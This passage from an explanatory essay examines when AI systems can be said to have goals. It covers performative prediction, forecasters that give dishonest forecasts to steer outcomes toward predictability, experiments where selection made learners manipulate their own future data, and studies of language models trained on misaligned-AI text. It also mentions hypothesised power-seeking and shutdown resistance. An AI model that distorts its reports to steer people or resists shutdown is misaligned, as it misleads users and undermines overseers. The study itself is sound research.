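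This difference affects how quickly the systems adapt. Suppose that after long practice, opening the chest loses 10 points instead of scoring 10. A planner that has opened it once and corrected its reward table can recalculate and take the coin in the next game. With the update rule from the earlier example, the learner's estimate for the chest falls from 10 to 0 after the first loss, but its estimate for the key is still 9. The learner takes the key in two more games before that estimate drops below the coin's.

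Dung classes the way the planner chooses as goal-directed rather than habitual control, but doesn't think it amounts to acting for reasons. He proposes a much more demanding standard for that, which is that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. His examples of beings that meet it are humans and perhaps intelligent animals, though he finds it conceivable that some current or near-future planners have the abilities that beliefs require. Someone who wants to predict a program's behaviour doesn't need to settle this dispute, only to know whether the program will change its choices as soon as its information about their consequences changes.

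### How far a chess program's goal reaches

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess program could have reason to acquire more computing power or to harm people who stood in its way. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, replies that designers define both the program's goal and the set of moves it searches, and that the goal has no meaning outside that set. With more computing power, the program would examine more chess moves, but it still wouldn't consider ways of obtaining more computers.

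This is right about an ordinary chess program, but because its search covers only chess moves, not because of what its goal means. Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes that a program whose search included actions away from the board could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro described. It gives the example of a military drone that can kill people and has been taught to play chess, and says nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent. The drone and the chess program can both have the goal of winning at chess, so that goal doesn't keep the chess program from acting away from the board.

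Connecting such a program to the internet wouldn't widen its search, because it would still compare only chess moves. But a developer could add other actions to the search without changing how the program scores a win. The original program's record of only playing chess would then be poor evidence that the new one was safe.

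## A forecaster whose forecasts change what happens

Suppose a newspaper's program prints only the probability that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. The program can't move money or contact anyone. But people read the number before deciding whether to withdraw, and a bank can fail because enough people expect it to. The program can therefore have a large effect on the event it forecasts, even though it outputs only one number.

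A prediction that changes what it predicts is called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example close to the loan program. A bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it estimates that the borrower is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 other economists proved that a forecast can influence events and still turn out correct.

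### Settling and steering

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things that "the best model" could mean when predictions are performative. Let θ stand for a model's weights, D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ for the model's error on one piece of data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error on the data it gives rise to:

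θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

It is performatively stable if, given the data it gives rise to, no other model would fit that data better:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A model is optimal if no other model would predict better when each is judged on the world its own use would produce, and stable if no other would predict better when all are judged on the world as the current model has made it.

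Some invented numbers, which don't come from the paper, illustrate the difference. Suppose the newspaper gives the same forecast *p* for many similar banks, and that announcing *p* makes the true chance of a run 0.1 + 0.7*p*. The program's error is (1 − *p*)² if there is a run and *p*² if there isn't.

One way to improve the program is to retrain it on what happened. If it starts by announcing 0.5, 45% of the banks suffer runs, so its developers retrain it to announce 0.45. Then 41.5% suffer runs, and so on. Each round shrinks the gap between the forecast and one third by 30%. One third is the stable forecast, where the forecast equals the true chance of a run. Its expected squared error is 1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)², or about 0.22.

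A different program might compare all possible forecasts and account for how each would affect the banks. It would announce a chance of 0, because that lowers the true chance of a run to 0.1 and the expected error to 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. This forecast has the lowest expected error, although it is false. Even announcing that a run was certain would give a lower expected error than the honest forecast, because the true chance would then be 0.8 and the expected error 0.20.

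Both programs have the same output channel and the same score, but only the one that accounts for its own influence steers. In this example, the steering happens to help the banks. If customers were slightly more nervous, so that announcing *p* made the true chance 0.2 + 0.7*p*, retraining would settle at a forecast of two thirds. The steering program would announce 1, because the score rewards making the banks' fate predictable, even if they are likely to fail. The true chance would then be 0.9 and the error 0.10.

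Sometimes several forecasts are stable. In the bank-run example that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use, the true chance after announcing *p* is

f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The forecast equals the true chance at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. By this formula (the calculations are not in the paper), retraining leads to 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it is above. So a poor first forecast could leave the banks with a 90% chance of a run, which the program would forecast accurately. A program that minimized squared error while accounting for its forecasts' influence would forecast a run with probability 1, and a run would then happen about 95% of the time.

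### The consequence-blind predictor

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, discusses oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. It calls a predictor consequence-blind if it takes no account of how its predictions change what it predicts, and consequence-aware if it does. The retrained program is consequence-blind, because each retraining fits it to the runs that occurred and ignores that another forecast would have led to different runs.

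A consequence-blind predictor needn't be accurate. If its developers had trained it only on data from before the newspaper published forecasts, when 20% of banks suffered runs, it would forecast 0.2, and publishing that forecast would raise the true chance to 0.24. Retraining fixes this because the new data reflect the program's influence, so the program can correct for that influence without calculating it.

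One could say that the retrained program has the goal of accuracy and pursues it badly. It responds when the effects of its forecasts change. If customers calmed down, so that the true chance became 0.1 + 0.2*p*, retraining would lower its forecast from one third to 0.125. The program and its retraining together therefore seem to pass Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its outputs had different effects.

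But if the program's goal is a low squared error, its failure is odd. Its error stays at 0.22 when 0.10 is achievable, and more data would not change that. A weak Go player loses because good moves are hard to find, whereas this program would keep forecasting one third even if finding the better forecast took a single line of arithmetic. If its goal is instead to match its forecast to the frequency of runs, it succeeds completely.

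Imagine a thermostat that turns its own dial until the setting matches the room's temperature. If turning the dial also affects the heater, the setting and the temperature will both change for a while and then stop where they agree. Nobody would conclude that the device had the goal of bringing the room to that temperature. The retrained program likewise changes its number to fit the banks. Its number also changes the banks, but nothing selects the number for that effect, so the program has at most the goal of matching, and no goal about whether banks fail. The steering program announces 0 because of what 0 does to the customers, so it does have a goal about the banks, which is to make them predictable.

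An observer could tell the retrained program from the steering program by changing how customers react. When the true chance goes from 0.1 + 0.7*p* to 0.2 + 0.7*p*, the retrained program's forecast moves from one third to two thirds, while the steering program's jumps from 0 to 1. A record of accurate forecasts is much less informative, although King and Mertens (2023), in a philosophical paper on self-fulfilling prophecies, point out that it seems to count in a predictor's favour. A shop that orders exactly as many loaves as it expects to sell, and always sells out, has a perfect record even if twice as many customers wanted bread. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasts can exactly match the chances they bring about while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

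A predictor can do harm even if it has no goal about the world. Suppose a man tends to do whatever a program predicts he will do. Each time the program is retrained, it will learn patterns that its own predictions have encouraged, and he may become steadily more predictable even though nothing was aiming for that. The goal may also be someone else's. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, discusses "performative power", a firm's ability to influence people through its predictions, and notes that firms with a lot of it can steer people towards more profitable outcomes. The firm then plans the steering, while the predictor may still have no goal about the world.

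### Whether a predictor could start to steer by itself

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting machine whose makers want it only to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. One worry in the story is that if the machine predicts a rise in stocks, the prediction will make them rise. Predicting a fall might be equally self-fulfilling, so something has to determine which of the two the machine predicts.

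Rubi and Johannes point out that a historical data set has no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Consequence-blind and consequence-aware predictors can therefore fit it equally well and differ only once people start acting on their answers. Rubi and Johannes think blindness to every kind of influence is unlikely to arise by default, but they find it plausible that many training procedures produce a weaker property, myopia, which means choosing each prediction only for its own accuracy and not for its effects on other predictions. A myopic oracle could still announce 0 in the bank example, because doing so lowers the error of that same forecast.

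In the online exchange *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a critic objects that the worry assumes an advanced goal-seeking agent locked in a box and told to predict, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. The reply is that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning one that chooses outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Generality is a reason to expect a good predictor to be able to reason about plans, since it may have to predict people who make them. It's a weaker reason to expect the predictor to choose forecasts for their effects, because doing so wouldn't have improved its fit to the past data.

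*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways steering could arise even if nobody trained a predictor on the effects of its predictions. The predictor might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select predictors by how well they do in the world. A predictor trained on historical data might generalize to steering once it knows that it can influence events. Or developers might stop using training methods that adjust the weights gradually. There is experimental evidence about selecting predictors by their results.

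### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning programs that can make their task easier by changing their own future data. They say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a program's score. The incentive is hidden if the program learns as though it weren't there, and revealed if the program would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training.

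In one of two very simple tests, the program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other has no randomness at the next step and is easy to predict. The wrong prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

In the other, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it now gets 0 for cooperating and ½ for defecting. If it defected last time, it gets −1 for cooperating and −½ for defecting. Defecting therefore always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so a program that ignores the future as intended should always defect.

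Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains a group of programs side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of programs from the best 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large groups, the programs often began to accept a lower score now for a higher one later, even though the researchers had not changed the score that defined good performance. Larger groups and shorter intervals made this more common.

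Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the selection step evaluates programs over a longer period than the programs' own learning covers. As evidence, they replaced population-based training with another outer method that maximized total reward over a set number of steps. This method revealed the incentive when it covered more than one step, but not when it covered only one.

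That explanation is incomplete, because population-based training revealed the incentive even when it selected after every step. The other explanation is a mistaken inference from correlation. A program that has been cooperating usually gets 0 when it cooperates, while one that has been defecting usually gets −½ when it defects, so cooperation appears to earn more immediate reward than it does. To test this, the researchers used Q-learning, the method behind the Atari program DQN, without any selection and with no weight on future reward. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

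This makes it harder to treat the results as evidence of goals. The Q-learning program cooperated because its estimates of immediate reward were wrong. Its calculations gave future reward no weight, although an onlooker might think it was cooperating to gain more later. In population-based training, the selection process responds to later effects, while each program's learning doesn't. Butlin would look for the goal in that history of selection. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour should at least expect such programs, in conditions like those of their training, to act as if they cared about later scores.

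The researchers also simulated a service that recommends news articles. In the simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see become more loyal while others drift away. The recommender, a small neural network, only had to predict what users would click. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 recommenders and a selection step every 10 time-steps, and 20 matching trials without it. With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

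Some of that change was built into the simulation and would have happened under any recommender, so the relevant comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, those trained with selection changed their users less than the others did, and above it, more. The researchers infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, testing a weak version of a system could give false reassurance about a stronger one.

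To remedy this, they tried context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program makes its environment easier, the next program there gets the benefit. In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small groups with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives two reasons why swapping may not work well. Programs return to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, and the copies become less alike over time.

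### Paying for honesty

Another approach is to change the score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. Squared error has this property, and so does the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule keeps this guarantee when forecasts affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. The invented bank example, which belongs to a family of cases they simulated, shows why. If the forecaster announces 0.30 instead of the honest value of one third, the true chance of a run becomes 0.31. Being wrong by 0.01 adds only 0.01², or 0.0001, to its expected squared error. But runs are now a little rarer and so easier to predict,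 which lowers the expected error by about 0.008. As a forecast gets closer to the honest one, the error added by misreporting usually shrinks faster than the forecast's effect on the world.

The best-scoring forecast can also be far from honest. With two possible outcomes and an influence of 0.5 (raising the forecast by 10 points raises the true chance by 5), it can be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules for two outcomes that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes, but these rules make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. They compare using such a rule to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that secures honesty may still favour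 one honest forecast over another. For example, if forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for a bank run would both be honest, the rule may give one of them a better score.

They had more success with procedures that hold the world fixed while adjusting the forecast, such as repeated retraining. Under suitable conditions, these procedures lead to honest forecasts. Which honest forecast a procedure reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point, so the forecast isn't selected for its effects. The remedy is to keep the predictor consequence-blind.

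But retraining can fail if the world reacts too abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) imagines a government that imposes social distancing if and only if a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid cases. If there are always many cases without distancing and never many with it, every forecast is wrong. The paper's solution is to forecast what will happen both with and without distancing. Both forecasts can then be correct, because neither depends on which policy the government picks.

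Conditional forecasts give the forecaster another incentive to steer what happens. Hudson repeats an example in which a decision-maker wants to maximize the chance of a good outcome. Action A gives a 50% chance and action B 25%. If the forecaster is honest about both, the decision-maker picks A, and the forecaster's average logarithmic score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, and the forecaster's average rises to −0.56 because the result of B is easier to predict.

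Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the other. If a false forecast leads to a more predictable action, both forecasters benefit equally, so neither gains from influencing the choice. He proved that a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give this incentive for honesty only if the forecasters' scores sum to a constant. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training on this relative score kept small neural networks from learning to manipulate the decision. It also stopped manipulation by networks that had already learned it, in one version faster than training in which forecasts couldn't influence outcomes. The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

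Rubi and Johannes describe another proposal, which is to keep a small random share of an oracle's answers secret until the event is over and train the oracle only on those. Its training then never rewards it for influencing anyone. But users may rephrase a question whose answer was hidden and see the answer anyway. Also, if two companies build such oracles, each oracle may predict a world in which people read the other's answer, and both can end up making the same self-fulfilling prediction.

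### Forecasts from language models

Researchers have studied forecasting with language models extensively since 2025, but most evidence on steering still comes from mathematics and small simulations. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-120b, a large language model, with five proper scoring rules. Most of these versions forecast better than the original model, and their strengths depended on the rule. The version trained on squared error had the best squared error, while the version trained on the logarithmic score had probabilities that best matched the observed frequencies. But the questions were about news events that had already happened, so steering could not have improved any score.

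Language models might forecast dishonestly in pursuit of a score even when they can't influence events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers questions whose answers mostly depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners, but one that mainly aimed to top the ranking should answer as if one of them were certain to win. According to the paper, it is unclear whether current models do this, since their answers aren't very consistent from one question to another.

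The theory has held up well, and later work has extended it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people whose data a developer sees behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model can look excellent on the data its developer checks. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) extends the concern from recommenders to language models, whose answers affect what their users ask next, and suggests that users can adapt more freely to a language model than to a recommender.

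One aim of this research could work against safety. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as looking for algorithms that produce models which do well on the data those models bring about. The steering program does better by that standard than the honest one.

No well-known experiment seems to have tested a language model whose forecasts change the outcomes it is scored on. A simple one could use the bank example. If researchers told a model how customers react and asked it to minimize its squared error, an answer of 0 would show only that it can steer the outcome when someone points out the opportunity and sets the target. A more revealing experiment would train a model on questions about past events, then tell it that readers will act on its forecast, without mentioning a score. An answer near one third would suggest that the model was trying to say something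 true, and an answer near 0 would suggest that it had learned to prefer a predictable world.

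## A language model trained only to predict text

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which they train the model only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT then get further training, but this section is about models that have only been pretrained.

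Such a model resembles the newspaper's forecasting program, except that it can output any text. People run it repeatedly, adding one predicted word at a time, to produce essays, plans and computer code. Some of this ends up on the web, where developers collect training text for later models. The model's predictions can therefore change the kind of text it predicts. If it has a goal, the obvious candidate is accurate prediction, which it could improve by making the world's text more predictable. Pretrained models don't appear to try this. That might be because they get so little information about the effects of their outputs, or because they have no such aim.

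### One error and two ways to reduce it

The idea that a predictor might try to change the world comes partly from active inference, a neuroscience theory. It holds that brains constantly work to reduce the difference between the sensations they predict and the ones they get. Suppose a woman expects her tea to be sweet and it isn't. She can remove the mismatch by revising her expectation or by adding sugar. Active inference treats both as the same process.

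We can measure the mismatch as surprise, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. If she was 90% sure of a sweet sip, an unsweetened one has a surprise of −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If she learns to expect unsweetened tea half the time, the same sip has a surprise of 0.7. If she keeps her expectation and adds sugar, the next sip has a surprise of 0.1. Brains probably can't calculate surprise exactly, so according to the theory they reduce "free energy", a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

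A creature that could revise all its predictions could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room and expecting darkness and silence. Defenders of active inference reply that some predictions are fixed. A person's body in effect predicts a temperature of about 37°C, and when the body gets colder, it shivers instead of lowering the prediction to 30. On this theory, a prediction works as a goal if the system keeps the prediction when it is wrong and changes the world to match it.

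Language models train on the same measure of surprise. If the text is "She put the kettle on" and the model gave "on" a probability of 0.1 after "kettle", its error is 2.3. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make "on" more likely. This uses only one of the two remedies, because the text is already written and only the predictions can change, just as the thermostat turned its own dial to match the room.

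### How a language model could act on its own input

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue that a language model fits the theory of active inference in most respects. Like a brain, it can generate the inputs it expects, and it learns by reducing prediction error. They compare its training to a life spent overhearing conversations, with the speakers and the year changing every few minutes. A listener who heard a woman draw her sword and threaten heretics would have to consider whether the scene came from a medieval war, a fantasy novel or a video game, and might find the invented worlds as real as the actual one. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why language models state falsehoods as fact.

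They also deny that such a model is purely passive. Its outputs can affect the world in at least four ways:

1. People put its text on web pages.
2. Users ask it for plans and carry them out.
3. Other software takes its text as input.
4. People pick up ideas from it, which changes how they think about things.

Any of these can change the text that developers later collect, so a model's outputs can affect its successors' training data. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the main gap in this feedback loop is that the model hardly perceives the effects of its actions. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and most effects of a model's outputs never reached its successor's training data.

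They describe three ways this loop could close. A model's outputs could appear on the web and enter the next model's training data, if developers don't filter them out. Developers could train later versions on conversations with users. Or a model could learn continuously, with its outputs and users' replies changing its weights while it is in use. They list these from loosest to tightest. In a tighter loop, the effects of a model's outputs return sooner and make up more of the training data, and the model that receives them shares more of its weights with the one that caused them.

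A tighter feedback loop would also help a model to recognize its own effects. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input is the footage from dozens of security cameras. To find herself in the footage, she could look for someone with her hair colour, but waving a hand and seeing who waves would work better. A pretrained model had no way to run such a test during training. Its training text may describe language models at length, but the model didn't produce an output and then observe what changed.

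### What a closed loop would not supply

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) see a deeper difference between living things and generative AI. To survive, an organism has to predict and control how its movements will affect what it senses. It constantly tests its model by acting on the world, and they argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding. Kulveit and colleagues, replying to an early version of this argument, expect most of the difference to disappear as the feedback loop between AI and the world gets tighter.

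A tighter feedback loop with the world would let a language model test its predictions, but it wouldn't give the model a prediction that it can't revise. Natural selection fixed the temperature an animal's body expects, because animals that came to expect the wrong temperature instead of correcting it would have died. A language model that learned continuously could still respond to every error by changing its weights. So even if Pezzulo and colleagues are wrong about understanding, they have identified a kind of fixed prediction that matters for goals.

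Teoharie (2026), in *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, agrees that language models don't work the way the free energy theory says brains do. One of his reasons is that a brain predicts its next input, whereas a language model predicts its own next output. That is true of a model writing an answer, but during pretraining the next word comes from the training text, so the model is predicting an input. His better reasons are that the model has no direct connection to its surroundings and generally doesn't update itself while people use it.

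Teoharie nevertheless thinks that language models acquire much of the human picture of the world, because people have already acted in it and written down what they found. He cites a test in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for human experts. Language models match people least well on concepts connected with movement. If he is right, a system can know a great deal about how its outputs would affect the world without choosing them for those effects, much as a sleeping woman still has her knowledge of the world without using it.

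Some of the disagreement comes from the term "active inference". *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, an online essay, distinguishes its use for a design for an intelligent system from its use for a general theory of agency. The general theory can describe almost anything that keeps itself in a stable state, so fitting it is weak evidence that a system has a goal, much as being able to describe Dennett's lectern as wanting to stay put is weak evidence that it has that desire. The design is more specific, because a system built that way selects actions by how much surprise it expects them to prevent, and pretraining doesn't build a language model to do that.

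### Failing to make text predictable, or not trying

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives a reason to think that the aim is missing. During pretraining, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, then continues with the same text whatever the model predicted. The model's outputs therefore have no effect on its later inputs, and training can't reward it for influencing them. The same was true of the image classifier AlexNet.

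Janus argues that an agent that valued predicting text correctly would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and keep people from shutting it down. Janus would find this behaviour very surprising in GPT language models, because their training gives them no reason to care about the consequences of their outputs.

When people use the model to write, it could make its own task easier, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. If it aimed only at low error, it could fill pages with a single word. But a good model given the start of a detective story normally continues it, with names and plot turns that it could not have predicted with confidence. Language models do sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, especially if the software that runs them always picks the most probable word. In human text, though, repetition is often followed by more repetition, so we don't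 need an aim to explain this.

Another test is whether the model would act differently if its outputs had different effects. Suppose researchers always followed an answer of "yes" with an easy passage and an answer of "no" with a hard one. A system that wanted easy text would start answering "yes" once it noticed the pattern, but a pretrained model should keep giving whichever answer best continued the text so far. If the text described the arrangement, the model could use that to predict what a writer in that situation would say, but it would have no evident reason to prefer easy passages itself.

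This is why the lack of feedback doesn't mean the model is failing to achieve a goal. The castaway who throws bottles into the sea would light a signal fire if she heard about the reef. Pretraining gives us no reason to expect a language model to respond similarly to news that the web was becoming harder to predict. Most plausibly, the model lacks the aim of making text predictable, and better information alone wouldn't give it that aim.

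A model trained only to predict text can still write about characters who pursue goals. *Simulators* gives the example of a prompt about a desperate smuggler with a bucket of radioactive material, which the model continues by working out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. With a different prompt, it would just as readily plan for the border guards, or let the smuggler fail for the sake of the story. Janus therefore calls the model a simulator and the characters "simulacra", and compares the model to the laws of physics. Physics governs everything a student does, but nobody blames physics when the student gets exam answers wrong.

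When a model writes a story about a smuggler who bribes officials, attributing a goal to the smuggler helps to predict the next few paragraphs, but attributing that goal to the model gives bad predictions as soon as the prompt changes. The smuggler's plan can still do damage, whether or not the model has that goal. If someone connected the model to software that paid the bribes, officials would receive real money.

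Janus's argument assumes that a model turns out as its training objective suggests, but training can produce tendencies that it never rewarded. Janus partly acknowledges this gap, listing as an open question whether powerful models will predict self-fulfilling prophecies. A model might fit past text perfectly without being a consequence-blind predictor, so the claim that pretraining produces only simulators needs testing.

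### A pull without a goal

Kulveit's descriptions of a closed loop differ in emphasis. In an earlier version of the argument, posted on a forum, he wrote that the loop doesn't require a model to want anything or have intentions. His example was a model that finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and training on those makes the next model more likely to produce it. The published paper warns of a "drive to modify the world" that would arise from reducing prediction error alone, without any effort to make the models more like agents.

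A toy calculation, with invented numbers, supports the forum version. Suppose that a phrase makes up 1% of human text, and that language models use it at twice the rate at which it appeared in their training text. Let *m* be the share of training text that is machine-written and *x* the phrase's rate in one generation's training text. Its rate in the next generation's training text is then

*x′* = (1 − *m*) × 1% + *m* × 2*x*

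and it stops changing when

*x* = (1 − *m*) × 1% / (1 − 2*m*)

If a tenth of the text is machine-written, the phrase's frequency settles at 1.1%. If four tenths is machine-written, the frequency rises to 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.0% in the first three generations and eventually settles at 3%. If half is machine-written, it rises by half a percentage point every generation without ever settling.

The phrase spreads although none of these models has the goal of spreading it. Each one uses the phrase more often than its training text does. Its spread makes text less predictable. If the phrase turns up at random in 3% of places instead of 1%, the average surprise for a predictor that knows the right rate rises from about 0.06 to 0.13 nats. A system with the goal of making text predictable would do better to stop using the phrase.

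The gap between the models and their training text also grows. At first they use the phrase 2% of the time after training on text where its rate is 1%, and eventually they use it 6% of the time after training on text where its rate is 3%. If they had matched their training text exactly, the phrase would have stayed at 1% unless all of that text was machine-written. So in this example the pull comes from a prediction error that training didn't remove. Kulveit's mathematical explanation spreads instead because people find it useful, but that doesn't require the model to have a goal either.

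The loop would produce something more like a drive only if it favoured models because of how they changed the world's text, much as population-based training favoured programs in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. But competing developers collect much of the same web text, so a model that made the web more predictable would help competitors' later models about as much as its own developer's. That should weaken the incentive, as context swapping did in those experiments.

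Phrases and explanations compete, because people repeat some and forget others. This favours the ones people like to repeat, which may or may not be easy to predict. A drive to make text predictable could arise more easily if a company kept training one model on the results of that model's own outputs.

### How much machine-written text comes back

In the slowest version of the loop, a model would train on web text that earlier models produced, and the web already contains a lot of such text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, captured between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest capture contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points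 a year after that.

AI-text detectors make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues estimated how often their two detectors missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text, and corrected for both. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower figure, with one of the same detectors flagging 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Sampling only English pages can't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. They counted any page with AI-edited text and corrected for detector errors, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages with significant signs of AI authorship.

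In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found such signs in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew puts at 10% to 15% of each sample and doesn't consider representative. Search Engine Journal reports that the marketing firm Graphite estimated the share at 49.9% for new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. All these numbers can be roughly right, because most of the web is older than the latest models and articles are only one kind of page.

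The share of machine-written text in a model's training data can differ from its share of the web, because it depends on what developers choose and filter out. Leading developers publish little about this. They could use detectors to filter out AI text, but one of the two that Visokay and colleagues used caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they applied it only to English pages. Favouring well-connected sites would help somewhat, since AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones. Developers could also rely more on text from before 2022, though the model would then know less about recent events. They also include some machine-written text deliberately, as with synthetic data.

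Bestvater and colleagues also measured something close to the phrase in the toy calculation. They counted words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in the first half of 2026. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common but remained rare.

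This is good evidence that models' habits reach the web, but weak evidence that training on machine-written text strengthens those habits. In the toy calculation with a tenth of the text machine-written, the phrase would rise from 1% to 1.1% even if the models never trained on one another's output and always used it 2% of the time. Feedback adds only about 0.03 percentage points. The favoured words show no obvious build-up either. They had reached about 26 per 10,000 by early 2024 and have changed little overall since, while the share of AI pages kept growing. Newer models may use those words less, which could hide a build-up. To detect feedback, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the machine-written pages.

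Earlier research on this loop mostly concerned "model collapse", the fear that models trained on other models' output would get steadily worse. In experiments up to 2024, models lost variety when each generation trained only on the previous one's output, but the damage was much smaller when the training data still included human text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate from the European police agency Europol that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The actual share is far lower, so experiments without any human text are weak evidence about current training. A collapsing model would also be a poor example of a system pursuing accuracy, because it gets worse at predicting human text.

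### When the text is about AI

One generation of language models could affect more than the vocabulary of the next. The web contains a great deal of writing about AI systems, including reports of how real models behaved and fiction in which AI systems turn on their makers. A model that learns to predict this text also learns what people expect an AI to do, and those expectations may shape what it writes when prompted to write as an AI.

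*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Some models got extra synthetic documents about AI systems that act against people's intentions, and others got extra documents about well-behaved ones. The first set of documents notably increased misaligned behaviour of the sort they described. The second set reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Further training after pretraining weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

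The researchers controlled how much of each kind of text the models got, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between web text and model behaviour. But it covers only half of the loop, because the researchers supplied the documents themselves. The experiment doesn't show how strongly a real model's behaviour affects what people write about it, or how much of that writing reaches its successors. The amounts of text they added may also differ from what a developer would collect by accident.

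Tice and colleagues call the effect self-fulfilling because descriptions of how AI behaves help to bring that behaviour about. A model could show this effect simply by continuing text in the way its training text suggests, without wanting the descriptions to come true. But the effect complicates goal attribution. If enough people write that language models seek power, later models may produce more text in which an AI seeks power. An observer who attributes that goal to the AI character will then predict its behaviour better, partly because people had published the same attribution.

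## A chat assistant trained on people's ratings

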